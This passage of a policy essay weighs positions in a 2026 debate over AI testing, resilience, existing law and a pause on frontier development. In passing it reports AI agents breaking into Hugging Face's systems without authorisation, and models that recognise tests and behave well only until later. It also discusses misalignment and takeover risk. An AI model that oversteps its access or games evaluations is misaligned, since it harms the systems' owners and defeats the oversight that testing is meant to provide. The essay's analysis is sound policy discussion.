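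But slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from a cyberattack, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before using it to cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a May 2026 update, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Their case against strict controls on models therefore rests on a separate argument about where defences work best.

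In their example, a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The request doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the criminal's plan exists only in other software. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest people, but accepting them would help the criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud regardless of who wrote the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

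They call this approach resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that test software automatically to find flaws. Fuzzers have been better than people at some of this work for years and are freely available, but they have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems and can fix the flaws they find.

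**Release tests in the sceptics' plan.** Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject tests before release. In the 2026 essay they rate voluntary evaluations as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time if done well. They count an intervention as more extraordinary the more it

- restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm,
- burdens companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it, and
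- bypasses the normal process of making laws.

The American AI Security Act would be extraordinary by the first two of these criteria but not the third, since Congress would have passed it. The order that froze Anthropic's models in June looks worse because the executive branch imposed it overnight.

They oppose licensing for two reasons. First, rivals, especially states, can match frontier models within months, so a government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would need ever stricter controls, eventually including limits on open models. Second, governments have overreacted to new technology before. The first draft of a US bill after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted encryption software, which later became the basis of online commerce.

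A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Suppose examiners find a set of flaws one month before a model's release, and defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. Half would still be vulnerable at release, but about 6 per cent would be three months later, when an open model with the same abilities might appear. Testing and resilience therefore work better together, but only if examiners tell defenders what they find. Hospitals and small public agencies may also need money and staff to make the repairs, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has been poor at organising this work.

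The argument is weaker for catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as the most speculative risk they discuss. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements later settled the question. By this reasoning, tests of how models behave are worth having because they could show whether the risk is real. The 2025 essay describes deception as an engineering problem and notes that companies already look for it in safety evaluations.

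The essay also argues that people would trust a system with consequential tasks only after it had proved itself in minor ones, and that a badly behaved system would fail early. This argument has held up less well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had trusted them to access. Models that recognise tests could also behave well in minor tasks and badly later. These cases weaken the claim that ordinary caution in adopting AI would prevent a catastrophe, though they don't establish that one is likely.

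Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the calculation of *p* × *a* × *L* above. They argue that nobody has similar past events or a precise model from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such estimates. They recommend measures that are useful whichever view of AI is correct, such as early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.

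According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, the argument is directed only at overly aggressive safety laws, such as the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024. It doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### Relying on existing law

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, goes much further than Narayanan and Kapoor. Newsio's *Coinbase CEO warns against AI regulation, calls for decentralization* (2023) reports his view that AI should not be regulated at all. He argued that the United States needed rapid progress, partly for national security, and that regulation tends to have unintended consequences. Unlock-bc quotes him attributing a "golden age of innovation" in software and the internet largely to the absence of regulation. He responded similarly to Hassabis in 2026. In Mowshowitz's unsympathetic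 paraphrase, Armstrong thinks AI is like software, so existing laws and incentives are enough and even an industry-run body is unnecessary.

The Advocates' *Freedom First* explains how existing law could apply to AI. Fraud law covers deception by AI, consumer protection law covers manipulative systems, and civil rights law covers discrimination whether a person or a machine caused it. It also warns that requiring government approval of what AI produces could violate the constitutional right to free speech. That objection is stronger against rules on a chatbot's opinions than against testing whether a model can break into a power station.

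Laws like these mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they deter a company only up to what it can afford to pay. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $250 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion to remove the danger, even though society would gain. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) similarly argues that AI companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of harms and are under pressure to outpace their rivals.

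Armstrong's history of the internet also leaves out a lot of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan, who share some of his distrust of regulation, recall that worms caused billions of dollars in losses and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. They think government action on cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the harm.

Market incentives can reward safety when regulators support them. Waymo, which had a cautious safety culture, became the market leader among self-driving car companies. Cruise took more risks and fell behind, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of its decline to the loss of its licence.

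Armstrong's position allows tests that companies run themselves, or that customers and insurers demand before they buy or cover a model, but not tests required by law.

### The companies' interest in alarm

Some critics suspect that the companies talk about imminent AGI because doing so benefits them. Kahn quotes Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, who called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap for an industry bent on racing to the AI horizon". A company that seems close to AGI attracts investors, and a company that helps write the rules can keep stricter rules away. Hassabis expects that the "Frontier Lab" designation would carry "significant prestige".

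The reactions to his plan partly fit this suspicion. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred an industry body to direct government regulation. The record of FINRA, on which Hassabis modelled his plan, isn't reassuring either. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it labelled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify.

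However, self-interest doesn't explain everything the companies want. Amodei has asked for mandatory testing by third parties, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups with weaker models, which suggests he isn't trying to keep small competitors out. People outside the companies make similar arguments. Marcus disputes the claim that AGI is near, so he gains nothing from it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a nonprofit, told reporters that Hassabis's voluntary scheme needs a clear path to mandatory rules and independent audits of compliance.

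The suspicion is most damaging where outsiders have to take the companies' word, as with the causes of Anthropic's acceleration. It barely weakens the case for cyber tests, because AISI has checked the danger itself. It is also a poor reason to oppose independent testing, since outside examiners are well placed to find out if companies exaggerate what their models can do. A better response to the companies' self-interest would be to accept testing but not let them choose the examiners or edit the reports.

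### The case for a pause or a halt

Others accept the warnings about AGI and think testing is far too weak a response. Nate Soares complained that Hassabis used the phrase "experts disagree" without saying that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5 per cent or at least 50. Aaron Scher mentioned estimates of up to 90 per cent. He thinks a technology that might kill everyone within a few years warrants an international treaty to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Connor Leahy wants to prohibit it outright.

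Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, reached a similar conclusion after METR's report. They wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. They think that companies are not on track to make such a system reliably follow human intentions, and that a flawed one would pass its flaws on to the successors it designed. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself.

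Amodei wants to slow AI down but rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI has great benefits, and that building it safely is possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would therefore proceed in this order:

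1. Pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If China is determined to race regardless, resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

The plan depends on China treating an American pause as a reason to negotiate rather than a chance to catch up. Lifland's third step limits the damage if China doesn't, but the US would already have given up part of its lead.

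Paul Christiano makes a more practical argument for slowing down now. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) presents three lectures in which he compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He would probably slow down until companies have the security and risk management to stop later, when it matters most. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by Mowshowitz, quotes him explaining that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its deployment, someone would quite likely steal or leak the system or the methods behind it. If a company races now and plans to stop at the last moment, stopping may therefore no longer help.

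Testing could contribute to a slowdown, because nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of AI without measuring it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, lists what outside assessors could measure to lay the groundwork for a pause: AI progress, the automation of AI research, and how companies divide their computing power. Assessors working inside the companies could also investigate incidents and collect evidence of risk.

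Existing measurements are too imprecise to enforce a strict speed limit. METR considered anything from about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible for Anthropic. If a law set the limit at twice the old rate, a court could not tell from that range whether Anthropic had broken it. A limit on the computing power a company uses for AI research might be easier to check, though the company could still speed up by finding better methods.

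Advocates of a pause reply that evidence doesn't stop anyone. METR's report changed many forecasts but gave nobody the power to slow Anthropic down. OpenAI chose to shelve a model and pause training, but it could choose differently next time. Christiano, who was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026, also doubts that risk assessment is mature enough to detect problems in time.

This objection is correct about tests without consequences, but a pause has some of the same problems. Someone has to define what companies must stop doing, check that they have stopped, and decide when they may start again. Jurkovic thinks a pause has to begin within six to 12 months to prevent a catastrophe in many of the cases that worry him. He would lobby the companies and California first, and turn to the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Another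 objection, from the subtitle of Patel's podcast page, is that if companies pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". A pause without public support might not last long.

This dispute depends more on how dangerous AGI would be than on whether it arrives a few years sooner or later. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a very rapid advance before 2029 at 50 per cent, and Erdil puts it at 20 per cent. All else being equal, a pause is 2.5 times as valuable on Kokotajlo's estimate as on Erdil's. It is ten times as valuable if the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe is 50 per cent rather than 5 per cent. People who agree that AGI will arrive in 2027 can therefore still disagree about whether to pause.

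### Measures that don't depend on the date

The table compares the three positions. Some entries are inferences from the reasons each group gives. The middle column describes Narayanan and Kapoor but not Armstrong, who would reject any new legal duty.

| Measure | Testing whatever the date | Resilience first | Pause or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests before release | Yes, but preferably mandatory | Yes, to give defenders time | Yes, but far too little |
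| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how far AI automates AI research | Useful | Useful as evidence | Essential |
| Government power to block a release | Yes, if the tests are good enough | No | Yes, but not enough |
| Emergency power over internal research | Only if AGI may be near | No | Yes |
| Immediate pause in frontier development | No | No | Yes |

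The first four measures are justified under all three views, though for different reasons. Even Armstrong could accept the first if it stays voluntary. People disagree about a power to block releases mainly because they differ in how much they trust governments and tests, and a later date for AGI wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The case for emergency powers over internal research, or for an immediate pause, does depend on AGI being near, or at least on a substantial chance that it is. Leahy's ban on superintelligence could be right whenever AGI arrives, but a government that expected AGI in 2050 would have decades to negotiate it. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. An immediate pause with no fallback could have the second fault. A law that gives examiners access now, and allows a halt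 only if they find that AI is taking over AI research, could avoid both, provided the examiners can recognise when that happens.

People who doubt that AGI is near also have reasons to support testing. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and be readier to change policy if its trajectory changes. An August 2026 essay on their list uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Repeating such studies inside the leading companies, on unreleased models, would be a direct way to find out when they can.
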